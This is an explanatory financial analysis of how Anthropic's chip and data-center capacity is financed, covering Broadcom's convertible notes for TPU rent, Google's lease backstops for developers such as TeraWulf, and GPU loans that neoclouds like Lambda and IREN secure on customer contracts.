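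None of the companies' known filings or announcements from that period supports the $71 billion figure. It most likely counts the June deal twice. Journalists described that deal as $36 billion while Apollo and Blackstone were selling it and as $35 billion once it closed, and the two add up to $71 billion. Park also puts Broadcom's support at about $30 billion, which matches the June deal alone. In August the vehicles had raised about half of what Park claimed, and since October they have had commitments for considerably more than $71 billion.

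## Broadcom's $42 billion of notes that pay the chip rent

Broadcom has also agreed to lend money to Anthropic itself. Anthropic can give Broadcom convertible notes instead of cash when chip rent is due, up to a total of $42 billion. That is nearly three times the $15 billion bank credit line that Anthropic was reportedly arranging before its listing, but less than 5% of the $900.9 billion Anthropic has committed to spend.

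The companies' Note Purchase Agreement took effect on 31 March 2026. Six days later, Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity starting in 2027. The loan became public on 1 October, when Reuters reported on the draft prospectus. Anthropic published the agreement on 26 October as exhibit 4.4.

### How a note replaces a rent payment

An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a quarterly fee under an equipment lease. Rijo reports that the notes only cover those fees and that no amount drawn on them may "be paid in cash". Anthropic therefore can't use the $42 billion to pay staff, build a data center or rent chips from another supplier.

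Suppose the fee for one quarter is $6 billion. If Anthropic pays in cash, it has $6 billion less in the bank and owes nothing more for that quarter. If it pays with a note, it keeps the cash and owes Broadcom $6 billion plus interest later. The note replaces the rent Anthropic owed, so its total liabilities stay the same, but its cash flow for the quarter looks $6 billion better than if it had paid in cash.

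The notes also change who owes the money. A subsidiary is legally a separate company, so its landlord normally can't demand the rent from the parent unless the parent has guaranteed it. Anthropic, the parent company, issues the notes, so Broadcom can demand repayment from Anthropic.

KSL reports that the notes could finance about a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion TPU lease. But that figure excludes interest, which the quarterly fees presumably include. At 6% interest, roughly the average rate on the debt in the June chip deal, the fees would total about $146 billion over five years, and the notes would cover 29% of them.

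In June, Broadcom transferred its leases on the first gigawatt of TPUs to Apollo's vehicle, and a second vehicle will own perhaps half of the chips due from 2027. Both have to pay their lenders in cash, so if Anthropic paid its rent to one of them with a note, someone else would have to provide the cash. Broadcom could do that and keep the note. Or the companies could use notes only for racks that Broadcom itself leases to Anthropic. Broadcom would then have paid to make the racks and would wait years for part of the rent.

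Broadcom can also name a financing partner, which would presumably buy the notes for cash. The landlord would then receive its rent on time, and the partner would wait for Anthropic to repay. This would move the risk from Broadcom to the partner, unless the partner insisted on a guarantee like the one Broadcom gave the senior lenders in June.

Anthropic has probably not issued any notes yet. It told investors it did not expect to sell any before its public offering, which closed on 20 November. The chips under the $125.2 billion lease start arriving in 2027, so there should be no rent for the notes to cover until then.

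### How the interest builds up

A note carries 9% annual interest if Anthropic issues it in normal conditions and 13% if it issues it during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". A note issued before a breach would apparently stay at 9%.

Broadcom adds the interest to the principal every quarter instead of collecting it in cash. Each quarter's interest is a quarter of the annual rate times the principal, including the interest already added. After *n* quarters at 9% a year, a $1 billion note has grown to $1 billion × 1.0225ⁿ.

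| Time since Anthropic issued a $1 billion note | Owed at 9% | Owed at 13% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | $1.09 billion | $1.14 billion |
| 3 years | $1.31 billion | $1.47 billion |
| 5 years | $1.56 billion | $1.90 billion |

At 9%, the interest is $22.5 million in the first quarter and $34.3 million in the twentieth. Paying it in cash every quarter would have cost Anthropic $450 million over the five years, while capitalising it costs $561 million, all due at the end. Five years is the length of the lease, but a particular note could run for longer or shorter.

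The total cost therefore depends on how early in the lease Anthropic uses the notes. The next table assumes that Anthropic uses the full $42 billion at 9% and repays nothing until the five-year lease ends, and that the $42 billion limit applies to the rent but not the interest.

| How Anthropic uses the notes | Owed when the lease ends | Of which interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $6 billion in each of the first seven quarters | $60.0 billion | $18.0 billion |
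| $2.1 billion in each of the twenty quarters | $52.3 billion | $10.3 billion |
| $6 billion in each of the last seven quarters | $44.9 billion | $2.9 billion |

The first pattern would help Anthropic most if its revenue arrived later than its chips. Anthropic would pay almost no cash rent for nearly two years, but would then owe $60 billion at about the time it needed to replace the chips.

Broadcom's terms are expensive for convertible debt. Lenders usually accept a lower rate on a convertible note than on an ordinary loan, because they may also profit from the shares. Amazon's convertible notes carry no interest. Broadcom charges slightly more than the 8.5% that the June vehicle pays its junior lenders, who have no guarantee or right to shares but do have a claim on the racks.

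With roughly $230 billion of cash after its public offering, Anthropic has little reason to borrow at 9%. The notes make more sense as a reserve for a year when it can't sell shares or borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

Even the 9% may not be the true cost of the credit, because a supplier that also lends can charge less interest and more for the hardware. If it charged $1.05 billion for chips worth $1 billion and lent the whole sum at 9%, the buyer would owe more than $1.14 billion after a year, an effective rate of more than 14%. The supplier could also sell the chips at a discount and earn its profit on the loan. Outsiders can't tell whether Broadcom did either, because Anthropic redacted the price of each chip pod, a large group of connected TPUs, from the contracts it filed.

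### Repayment in shares

If the notes convert, Anthropic pays part of its chip rent with shares. At the offering price of $83, the $42 billion would convert into about 506 million shares, or nearly 3% of the company. If the share price halved and the notes converted at the lower price, Anthropic would have to issue about a billion shares, or more than 5%.

The conversion price determines who gains from a change in the share price. Suppose the conversion price is fixed at $83. If the shares double to $166, Broadcom can convert its $42 billion of notes into shares worth $84 billion, at the expense of Anthropic's other shareholders. If the shares fall to $41.50, Broadcom is better off keeping the notes and waiting for cash. Anthropic would then have to find the money when selling new shares would raise much less.

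If the notes instead convert at the market price on the day, Broadcom gets roughly $42 billion of shares whether the price is high or low, and a lower price dilutes the other shareholders more. Because several conversion prices are redacted, public shareholders can't easily estimate how much their stakes could be diluted.

### The restricted account

Anthropic's money is the only money known to have moved under the arrangement so far. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 and may have to add more in certain circumstances. Restricted cash belongs to the company that deposited it, but the company can't spend it freely.

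The account probably works like a tenant's security deposit. If Anthropic owed Broadcom $10 billion on its notes and had $2 billion in the account, Broadcom could lose at most $8 billion. In effect, Anthropic would have borrowed only $8 billion, but it would pay 9% interest on the full $10 billion, minus whatever the deposit earned.

The deposit was due in April 2026, although Anthropic is unlikely to need the loan before 2027. Broadcom was already taking risks for its customers by April, because it makes its chips to order and has to commit to its own suppliers long in advance. On 3 May, it had $128.1 billion of purchase commitments across all its customers that it could not cancel without penalty, with $55.2 billion for fiscal 2027 and $72.9 billion for fiscal 2028. If Anthropic dropped out before its lease began, Broadcom would still have to pay for the parts, and the deposit may partly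 protect it against that.

Lenders often ask for more collateral when a borrower's finances get worse. If this agreement also requires Anthropic to add money in that case, Anthropic would have to lock up more cash when it was already short of it and considering notes for that reason.

### Why a default cuts off the notes

According to Anthropic's prospectus, a default that made much of its rent due immediately could also limit its use of the $42 billion. This applies to both payment defaults, such as missing a quarterly fee, and performance defaults (breaking another promise in the contract).

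If rent is $6 billion a quarter, a tenant that defaulted after two years could owe the remaining $72 billion at once. The $42 billion of notes would fall far short of that, even if the tenant had never used any of them.

Broadcom has a good reason not to accept notes for that larger bill. A landlord demands all the rent at once because it no longer trusts the tenant to pay over time. If the tenant could pay with a note, the landlord would exchange one promise from a failing company for another and would still be waiting for its money. The vehicles would be worse off than such a landlord, because their lenders would still expect cash.

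The 13% rate suggests that Broadcom would accept at least some notes during a breach. Dina also writes that Anthropic could make "limited use" of the facility in a default. This may mean that Anthropic could keep paying ordinary quarterly fees with notes at the higher rate while it fixed the problem, but could not use notes for rent that had fallen due early.

The notes therefore mainly help a company that is healthy but temporarily short of cash, for example because a fall in the stock market has made it postpone a share sale. They protect a company much less if its customers have left for good. Anthropic would also have to use the notes before it missed a payment, so it has a reason to use them early if it expects trouble. For the same reason, investors would probably take a large issue of notes as a bad sign.

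### A lender that also sets the price of chips

Anthropic said in its prospectus that Broadcom's role as both hardware supplier and financing partner creates "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to compute. It added that Broadcom's decisions on prices and hardware could limit how much infrastructure Anthropic can obtain.

A bank that lends to a chip buyer wants the buyer to order no more than it can afford. Broadcom earns money on every order, so it has a reason to finance chips that a more cautious lender would not. If Anthropic wants to slow its orders to save cash, that would help Broadcom as a lender but hurt it as a supplier. As a large lender, Broadcom also has influence over Anthropic, which might hesitate to move work to Amazon's or Nvidia's chips while it needs Broadcom to accept notes or overlook a breach.

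Broadcom is also developing custom chips with OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, in a 10-gigawatt program, according to Tom's Hardware. If Broadcom could not make enough chips for both companies, it would have to decide whose order to fill first. It might favor Anthropic, which would have trouble repaying Broadcom's loan without chips, or it might prefer a customer that pays in cash.

In some ways, though, a supplier is a safer lender for Anthropic than a bank. Broadcom has guaranteed much of the two leasing vehicles' debt and owns $1.0 billion of Anthropic's shares. It would lose a great deal by forcing Anthropic into default over a minor breach, so it has more reason than most creditors to renegotiate.

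### Broadcom and Nvidia

Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia is using "a massive amount of its balance sheet" and that Broadcom "is having to follow suit". Nvidia has invested in companies that buy or rent its chips and has supported their financing. KSL likewise describes Broadcom's loan as a way to use its financial strength to sell more chips.

황 (2026), in *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원*, contrasts Broadcom's approach with the platform that Nvidia announced in August with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. Under that arrangement, the financial firms are supposed to value the equipment independently and invest their own money, whereas Broadcom takes on part of the financial risk itself. But Nvidia's platform is still mostly a plan, and Nvidia has also backed some deals directly, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

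Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, gave a more optimistic explanation in the October announcement of the $63 billion vehicle, saying that the deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth". If he is right, Anthropic should rarely need Broadcom's notes. But Broadcom's support covered 69% of the lenders' money in that deal, so it is good evidence that lenders will finance Anthropic's chips with Broadcom's help and much weaker evidence that they would do so without it.

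### What Broadcom gains and what it could lose

The loan helps Broadcom sell far more chips. Its AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter to 2 August, more than three times the figure a year earlier, according to Broadcom's *Financial News*. It forecast $21.7 billion for the following quarter, about $115 billion for its 2027 fiscal year and $230 billion for 2028. That last figure averages $57.5 billion a quarter, so Broadcom needs customers to buy well over twice as many chips as they do now, and few companies can pay for that many in cash.

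KSL reports that Anthropic is likely to be Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would earn $21 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. The 2027 estimate equals the amount Broadcom has offered to lend Anthropic. Both estimates may be too low because Mizuho published them in March, before the companies announced the larger TPU deal.

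Broadcom could make a profit on the chips even if it never collected on the notes. If it received about $125 billion for the TPUs and lost the full $42 billion, it would keep $83 billion, and it would lose money only if the chips had cost it more than about 66 cents per dollar of sales. In the quarter to 3 May, its chip business spent 38 cents per dollar of revenue on production, research and administration, excluding costs such as share-based pay. The figure is probably higher for TPU racks, because they contain many parts that Broadcom buys from other companies.

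This calculation leaves out Broadcom's guarantees to the vehicles' senior lenders, which could cost it up to $72.5 billion. If Anthropic could not repay its notes, it would probably have stopped paying its rent too, and Broadcom could then have to pay those lenders as well. Together, the notes and guarantees come to as much as $114.5 billion before interest, about the same as the AI chip revenue Broadcom projects for fiscal 2027.

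Broadcom is unlikely to owe or lose that whole amount at once, because its two kinds of exposure, the rent it guarantees and the notes it holds, partly replace each other. When Anthropic pays $6 billion of rent in cash, Broadcom's guarantee shrinks and its total risk falls. If Anthropic instead pays with a note that Broadcom keeps, the guarantee still shrinks, but Anthropic owes Broadcom another $6 billion, so Broadcom's risk stays roughly the same at first and then grows as interest accrues.

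Robert Leitao, a managing partner at the investment bank Rothschild & Co, told Reuters that all this financing looks like "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies", presumably Anthropic and OpenAI. Broadcom supplies chips to both. Its five largest end customers accounted for about 45% of its revenue in the quarter to May, and a slump in demand for AI would hit several of them at once. Broadcom would then sell fewer chips while it waited for Anthropic to repay its notes.

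## Data-center buildings, construction debt and Google's guarantees

Anthropic's leased chips need buildings with power and cooling, and other companies also borrow to construct them. A developer finds a site with a large power connection, signs a long lease with a tenant, borrows against the lease to build, and repays its lenders from the rent. The tenant usually pays no rent until the building is ready, so the developer's shareholders and lenders cover the cost of construction for a year or more.

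### What lenders want from a lease

The borrower is normally a special-purpose company set up to hold the building and its lease. If the tenant stops paying, the lenders can seize the building, but they still have to find a new tenant. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes the credit rating of a data-center bond as "in substance, a rating of the lease".

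Lenders therefore count only the rent that a tenant can't avoid. An option to renew adds almost nothing, because the tenant may not use it, and a right to cancel at will would make the lease nearly worthless as security. Lenders also prefer the tenant to pay for taxes, insurance and maintenance, which leaves more of the rent to repay the loan.

However well a lease is drafted, the protection it gives is limited by the tenant's credit and any guarantee. Anthropic is hard to judge as a tenant because it was founded in 2021, so a twenty-year lease is four times as long as the company has existed, and it does not yet have an investment-grade rating.

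A strong guarantor raises the limit. Clifford Chance compares two bonds from the same developer, Hut 8. At River Bend in Louisiana, a large cloud company guarantees an unrated tenant's rent, while at Beacon Point in Texas a large cloud company is the tenant. Investors accepted a yield only about 0.2 percentage points lower at Beacon Point. On River Bend's $3.25 billion of debt, that is about $6.5 million a year. The two bonds also differed in timing and construction terms, but the small gap suggests that investors considered the guarantee almost as good as a strong tenant.

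### From the Fluidstack plan to Anthropic Direct

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, with Fluidstack as its data-center partner. Its annualized revenue was then below $9 billion, so it could not have paid for this alone. Epoch AI identified five sites where project companies had borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers for Fluidstack, which leases the space and supplies it to Anthropic. The $34.5 billion of notes behind the June chip deal brings the total to $49.7 billion, close to the amount Anthropic announced. Anthropic's investment was therefore largely a commitment to pay rent on infrastructure that other companies borrowed to finance.

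The plan grew into a program called Anthropic Direct. Partners secure the land, power and facilities and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the sites and the chips itself. According to Forlini, Anthropic expects the program to make up a growing share of its compute investments and to bring "long-term economic advantages". Presumably it hopes to keep some of the margin that a cloud company would charge. But it has to coordinate buildings and chips from different companies, and if a building is late, it could owe rent on chips it has nowhere to install.

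Anthropic signed its large chip lease with Broadcom in April and a lease of this kind for a campus in Kentucky in July, both before the date of around 30 September 2026 that Forlini gives for the program's first purchase and lease commitments. That is more likely the date of the accounts.

Anthropic Direct is also meant to make the company less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It reduces Anthropic's need for Google's cloud service, but Anthropic still depends on Google to design the chips for many of these sites and to guarantee much of the rent.

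### TeraWulf's Kentucky campus

TeraWulf, which started out mining bitcoin, is building three data centers for Anthropic on the site of a former aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky. It had revenue of $44.8 million in the second quarter of 2026 and equity of $148 million at the end of June. Lenders would be unlikely to lend a company of that size billions of dollars without a lease from a large tenant.

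TeraWulf raised money for its Kentucky site before Anthropic signed its lease in July, so investors who bought TeraWulf shares in April took the risk that no tenant would come. In March 2026 the company arranged a bridge facility, a short-term credit line, of up to $500 million for the site, according to TeraWulf's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). In April it sold 54.5 million shares at $19 each, raising about $1.04 billion to help fund the site, repay bridge loans and buy new sites. 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026) reports that on 4 November, the day TeraWulf announced Google's support, the shares closed at $11.70, 38% below the April price.

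The landlord is Raylan Data, a TeraWulf subsidiary, according to capefearadvisors. TeraWulf (2026) expects about $19 billion of rent over twenty years, or up to about $33 billion if Anthropic uses both five-year extensions. Rent would average about $1.4 billion a year during the extensions, compared with $950 million during the first twenty years, so it probably rises over time. Both totals fit a rent that starts near $730 million a year and grows by about 2.7% annually.

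| Kentucky campus | Total | Per megawatt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | About 401 megawatts | — |
| Estimated rent in the first full year | $730 million | $1.8 million |
| Planned bonds | About $5 billion | $12.5 million |
| TeraWulf's own money | About $1 billion | $2.5 million |
| Bonds and TeraWulf's money together | About $6 billion | $15 million |

The two funding figures come from a Financial Times report, which Faisal relayed on 4 December in *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (2026). Morgan Stanley is leading the bond sale, which The News International expected to start within days (*AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale*, 2026).

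The Kentucky campus's budget of $15 million per megawatt is well above the $8–10 million that TeraWulf gives for its Lake Mariner campus in New York. At the Lake Mariner rate, the Kentucky campus would cost $3.2–4.0 billion. Some of the difference may be interest, because TeraWulf has to pay its bondholders before it collects much rent. At 7.5%, interest from the bond sale until mid-2028 would be over $500 million. The Kentucky money also pays for power infrastructure, and construction prices may have risen.

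TeraWulf had not yet set the interest rate on the Kentucky bonds. Its Lake Mariner bonds pay 7.75%, and its chief financial officer, Patrick Fleury, said the yield on its first project bond was about 7%. At 7–8%, interest on the Kentucky bonds would be $350–400 million a year, about half of the first full year's rent.

The rent could pay off the whole debt over twenty years. Repaying $5 billion in equal installments over that period at 7.5% would take about $490 million a year, well below the rent. But the Lake Mariner bonds that TeraWulf sold in October 2025 are due in 2030. If the Kentucky bonds also last five years, they will be due around the end of 2031, after about three and a half years of full rent. By then TeraWulf would have collected about $2.6 billion in rent and paid $1.3 billion of it in interest, leaving enough to repay at most about a quarter of the principal. It would have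 to refinance the rest, so the bondholders would depend on new lenders as well as on Anthropic.

In August TeraWulf expected to deliver the first capacity in the second half of 2027 and the last in early 2028. By November it expected to deliver the first in late 2027 and the last in the second quarter of 2028. Each quarter of delay to the whole campus would postpone about $180 million of rent, while TeraWulf would still owe roughly $90 million of interest.

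### When Google pays in Kentucky

Google's guarantee of the Kentucky rent starts only when the last data hall is running. Until then, the bondholders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings and on Anthropic to pay for any halls it has already received. Clifford Chance classes bonds as high-yield (below investment grade) if a cloud company's support starts this late. This helps explain why TeraWulf plans to sell high-yield bonds despite Google's guarantee.

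The backstop ends after Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months. TeraWulf expects this to happen in 2028, when the last hall should open, so Google might cover the rent for only a few months or not at all. But Blackstone has told investors that Anthropic may not get an investment-grade rating right after its listing. If TeraWulf is right, the lenders will depend on Anthropic alone for most of the twenty-year lease, even if its rating later falls.

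Google can also withdraw its support in some circumstances. Under the form of the agreement that TeraWulf filed, Google has to keep supporting a lease during the first six years if TPU pods there can use 50% or more of the power set aside for Anthropic's hardware (Brinsa, 2026, *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*). Google's support is therefore most secure if Anthropic fills the halls with Google's chips. If Anthropic wanted to switch to Nvidia's GPUs, it would have to consider that its landlord's lenders could lose Google's support.

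This protection would last six years from the middle of 2028, until the middle of 2034, so it would outlast a five-year bond. But anyone who refinanced that bond at the end of 2031 would have less than three years of protection left.

The most Google could have to pay depends on what the agreement covers. At Lake Mariner, its backstop is $3.2 billion, equal to the debt. A similar limit in Kentucky would be about $5 billion, while a guarantee of all the rent could cost Google up to $19 billion.

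Anthropic and TeraWulf both pay Google for the Kentucky guarantee. At Lake Mariner, Google instead received warrants to buy about 14% of TeraWulf for almost nothing. The warrants proved very expensive for TeraWulf's other shareholders. At the end of June 2026, TeraWulf valued its outstanding warrants, presumably mostly Google's, at $1.82 billion, more than half of the $3.2 billion that Google could have to pay. The rise in their value accounted for $972 million of TeraWulf's $1.37 billion net loss in the first half of the year. At TeraWulf's market value in early November, a 14% stake was worth only about $800 million, so a fee may now suit both sides better.

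### The other landlords

Most of the sites in the table belong to the Fluidstack plan, and the figures for their capacity and debt are from Epoch AI. Information on the backstops at Lake Mariner and Abernathy is from Paul, Weiss, the law firm that advised TeraWulf, and information on the Barber Lake backstop is from blockindustry's *Google and TeraWulf Launch $3b Green Bitcoin and AI Venture*. Quartz (2026) reported on the Texas campus of Nexus Data Centers at the end of July.

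| Site and developer | Direct tenant | Megawatts | First lease term | Debt | Google's backstop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lake Mariner, New York (TeraWulf) | Fluidstack | 378 | 10 years | $3.2 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake (Cipher) | Fluidstack | 207 | 10 years | $1.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Abernathy, Texas (joint venture with Fluidstack) | Fluidstack | 168 | 25 years | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
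| River Bend, Louisiana (Hut 8) | Fluidstack | 245 | — | $3.25 billion | Yes |
| Meridian Arc (Next Frontier and Fluidstack) | Fluidstack | 430 | — | $5.7 billion | Yes |
| Hawesville, Kentucky (TeraWulf) | Anthropic | 401 | 20 years | About $5 billion planned | Yes |
| Texas campus (Nexus) | Anthropic | — | — | $14 billion bridge loan | Yes, on four leases |

At the Fluidstack sites, Anthropic's rent passes through an extra company, Fluidstack, before it reaches the project company, which pays its lenders. Google promises to cover Fluidstack's rent rather than Anthropic's. But Fluidstack would struggle to pay if Anthropic stopped paying, so Google is indirectly exposed to the risk of Anthropic not paying here too.

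The newer projects, River Bend and Meridian Arc, each have about $13 million of debt per megawatt, compared with about $8 million for Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and Abernathy. Higher building costs may explain part of the increase. Lenders may also have become willing to finance a larger share of each building. River Bend's bonds are rated BBB minus, the lowest investment-grade rating, and lenders usually advance more against the same rent if they consider it safer.

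Barber Lake's debt is about $330 million more than the reported backstop. Either Google later increased its support or some of the lenders accepted the risk of an unrated tenant. Google also received a 5.4% stake in Cipher.

TeraWulf has agreed to sell its 50.1% stake in the Abernathy joint venture for about $530 million. In June, the stake was valued on its books at $424 million. Such a sale can make a developer money long before the 25-year lease ends, and the debt would normally stay with the project company.

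The Nexus campus has borrowed by far the most, through a $14 billion bridge loan, which the borrower normally repays by selling longer-term debt. Google's guarantee covers four Anthropic data-center leases and the related contracts to buy power from a 1.6-gigawatt gas plant on the site. Quartz reports that Google gave only as much support as the lenders required and expects to receive about 20% of the project.

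### Google's total guarantees

Alphabet, Google's parent, had signed $48.0 billion of backstops for other companies' data-center leases by 30 September 2026, up from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025, according to its quarterly report (Sean 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). Alphabet had promised another $27.7 billion that it had not yet put in place, including $10.0 billion for Crux AI, its computing venture with Blackstone.

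The Kentucky agreement dates from November, so it can't be in the signed total of $48.0 billion, though Alphabet may have counted it among its promises. Alphabet names neither the developers nor the tenants, and some of the backstops may be unrelated to Anthropic. The known amounts at Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and Abernathy add up to $5.9 billion, or 12% of the signed total.

Much of the growth came in the first half of 2026. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that the total had risen from $6.5 billion the previous September, and described the guarantees as a way for Google to sell chips that compete with Nvidia's. Shah (2026), citing The Information, reported that Google's executives expected revenue from TPUs to exceed the obligations. The condition in the Kentucky agreement supports this explanation. At the June chip deal's price of about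 $35 billion a gigawatt, the TPU racks needed to fill the Kentucky campus would cost roughly $14 billion, although Broadcom and its suppliers would receive much of that money.

Shah said the guarantees covered about 2.4 gigawatts across roughly ten projects and were not yet active because the sites were unfinished. An exception was Lake Mariner, where TeraWulf delivered a building in early July. That activated $600 million of Google's $3.2 billion in support there, and the rest takes effect as the other leases begin.

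If the $44 billion covered those 2.4 gigawatts, it came to about $18 million per megawatt. This is more than the debt per megawatt at any Fluidstack site, which suggests that some guarantees cover rent or power contracts as well as construction debt.

Google could afford to pay the full $48.0 billion. Its parent, Alphabet, brought in $127.1 billion of cash from its business in the first nine months of 2026, or about $48.0 billion every three and a half months. Google would also be unlikely to owe the whole sum at once, because the backstops last up to fifteen years and the exposure shrinks as tenants pay their rent. But Alphabet spent $132.0 billion on its own equipment and buildings in the same nine months, more than its business brought in, so it would have to borrow, draw on savings or build less if many tenants failed together.

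### Who controls the buildings if a tenant fails

If a tenant covered by Google's backstop stops paying, Google can, besides paying the rent, take over the lease for its own use or sublet the space, according to Sean. In some circumstances it can also end the backstop by making a termination payment. Epoch AI describes similar options at Lake Mariner, where any termination payment goes toward the project's debt.

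Brinsa argues that such guarantees work like insurance if AI revenue arrives on time, but more like ownership if it is late. A guarantor that takes over a finished campus immediately gets land with a large power connection, which takes years to secure, without having paid for construction. Google also competes with Anthropic, so the same event could weaken a competitor and give Google that competitor's data centers.

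Whether Google would want the buildings depends mostly on what they would rent for. Suppose Anthropic stops paying in Kentucky after two years, when the rent is about $770 million a year, and Google can take over the lease under its guarantee. If similar space costs 50% more elsewhere, Google saves about $385 million a year by moving in. If similar space costs 40% less, Google loses about $310 million a year by subletting at that lower rent.

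The loss is more likely. When space is scarce, a tenant in trouble can sublet its data halls or sell its lease, so it has little reason to default on a lease with below-market rent. Clifford Chance advises landlords to allow such transfers if the new tenant is financially strong enough. A guarantor will therefore tend to take over leases that nobody else wants at that price. It could still get a lease that others want if the tenant fails through its own mistakes while demand for AI stays strong, and collapses too quickly to find a buyer.

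Google also has a lot more space coming. Its parent had signed $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet started and owned $145.3 billion of assets not yet in service, so in a general slump it would probably already have too many buildings. It owns 13.4% of Anthropic, a stake worth about $200 billion at the price of the public offering, and would lose far more from Anthropic's failure than it could gain from a few cheap leases.

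Google is therefore unlikely to be guaranteeing rent mainly in the hope of a default. It gave Nexus's lenders only the minimum support they required, which also suggests that it sees the guarantees as a cost. Brinsa's argument is stronger for the years before any default, when Google can influence which chips go into the Kentucky halls.

After a default, Google could have the right to Fluidstack's data-center halls but not to the TPU racks inside them. Those racks come from the June chip deal, and Broadcom can take over their lease if Anthropic stops paying. Neither Google nor Broadcom could then run the site without the other's agreement.

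## Rented GPU capacity and loans secured on customer contracts

Anthropic also rents Nvidia GPUs from neoclouds, which own and run the chips and owe the debt used to buy them. Lenders to a neocloud often have no guarantor like Broadcom or Google, so they rely on the neocloud's contract with its customer.

### How a neocloud borrows against a contract

A neocloud first signs a customer to a contract lasting several years. It then typically sets up a special-purpose vehicle to hold the servers for that customer, and lenders take a claim on both the servers and the customer's payments. The payments usually go into an account that the lenders control. That money covers running costs first, then interest and principal, and the neocloud gets what is left.

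Many of these loans are delayed-draw term loans, in which lenders commit a sum at the start and pay it out in stages. CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion loan of this kind in March 2026. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on the loan, calls it the first GPU-backed financing with an investment-grade rating. Moody's rated it A3, three steps above the lowest investment grade.

The neocloud has to pay for its servers before its lenders release the money. Suppose it orders three clusters of servers at $400 million each, and its lenders agree to lend 80% of each cluster's cost once it is running. The neocloud has to find $400 million for the first cluster before it can draw $320 million. It might use its shareholders' money, a short-term loan, credit from the server maker or an advance from the customer. If the third cluster starts six months late, the last $320 million also arrives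 six months late, although the neocloud may already have paid for the servers.

Lenders also want to be repaid before the chips lose their value. Lambda must fully repay its August 2026 loan by 31 December 2030, on a schedule matched to the customer's payments and the useful life of the servers (Lambda, 2026). If the customer keeps paying, Lambda's lenders won't depend on a refinancing to get their money back, whereas TeraWulf's bondholders probably will after about five years.

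### The loan against a Microsoft contract

Lambda is also the company in Nimani's newsletter that borrowed about $1 billion against a contract with Microsoft. JPMorgan arranged the short-dated debt and marketed it to private placement investors, according to TNW, which relayed a Bloomberg story based on anonymous sources. 中财网's *Lambda获10亿债务融资购英伟达AI芯片租给微软* (2026) explains that Lambda expects to install the chips and earn money from them quickly, which would let it repay the debt soon.

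Neither article gives an interest rate or a maturity date, but a loan that Lambda announced five weeks later may be the same debt. *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Lambda closed the $1.008 billion loan on 1 October at a fixed rate of 6.78%. Lambda marketed it to insurers and other fixed-income investors. The servers and the customers' payments secure the loan, and Moody's rated it Baa1, one step below CoreWeave's loan.

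The two loans are probably the same. They are almost the same size, and insurers are typical buyers of private placements. Lambda also described the October loan as its first fixed-rate financing in the United States, which would be hard to reconcile with a separate private placement in August, since private placements usually carry fixed rates. However, the October loan pays for servers for two customers with investment-grade ratings. Lambda hasn't named them, and Bloomberg's sources named only Microsoft.

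Lambda has closed two other loans of about $1 billion this year, which are easy to confuse with this one.

| Closed in 2026 | Amount | What it pays for | Interest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 May | $1.0 billion | General expansion | — |
| 27 August | $926 million | Servers for Nvidia | SOFR plus 3.00 percentage points |
| 1 October | $1.008 billion | Servers for two customers, probably including Microsoft | 6.78%, fixed |

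SOFR is a benchmark rate for borrowing dollars overnight, so the interest on the August loan rises and falls with market rates. Lambda created the May facility by expanding a $275 million credit line from the previous year (Lambda, 2026).

Nvidia, the customer behind the August loan, is Lambda's largest customer and, unusually, also its investor and supplier (Dina, 2026, *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor*). Lambda borrows money, buys Nvidia's chips with it and rents them back to Nvidia. Investors still offered about $2 billion for the loan, more than twice what Lambda wanted. They were relying on Nvidia, a far stronger company than Lambda, to pay the rent.

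### A lease or a service

Lambda's contract with Microsoft is probably a service agreement in form, although TNW writes that Microsoft will "lease" the chips. Davis Polk was Lambda's law firm on the August loan, and its *Lambda $926 million senior secured term loan B facility* describes servers that deliver "compute services" dedicated to one customer. Lambda probably uses similar terms for Microsoft.

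If "dedicated" means that Microsoft controls specific machines, Microsoft may have to record the contract as a lease, even if the contract describes a service.

For lenders, the main difference between neocloud loans and the leases that Apollo and Blackstone financed in June is who has to keep the machines working. Under the leases, the vehicle supplies racks and Anthropic owes rent for them. A neocloud has to deliver working computing capacity every month, and its customer may pay less, or leave, if the service is poor. If the neocloud goes bankrupt, its lenders need another company to run the servers before they can collect from the customer.

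Lenders also need to know that the customer can't cancel the contract. Microsoft's standard purchasing terms let it end a contract with or without cause, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Its contract with IREN, another company that rents out GPUs, specifically excludes that right. Without the exclusion, IREN's lenders would have had little security beyond a claim on used chips.

### When the customer is Anthropic instead of Microsoft

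IREN has borrowed to serve customers with strong credit and customers with weak credit, so its loans give an idea of how borrowing changes when a neocloud rents to Anthropic, which doesn't yet have an investment-grade rating.

| | For the Microsoft contract | For customers without an investment-grade rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount borrowed | $3.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Interest rate | 7.05–7.12% | 9.0% |
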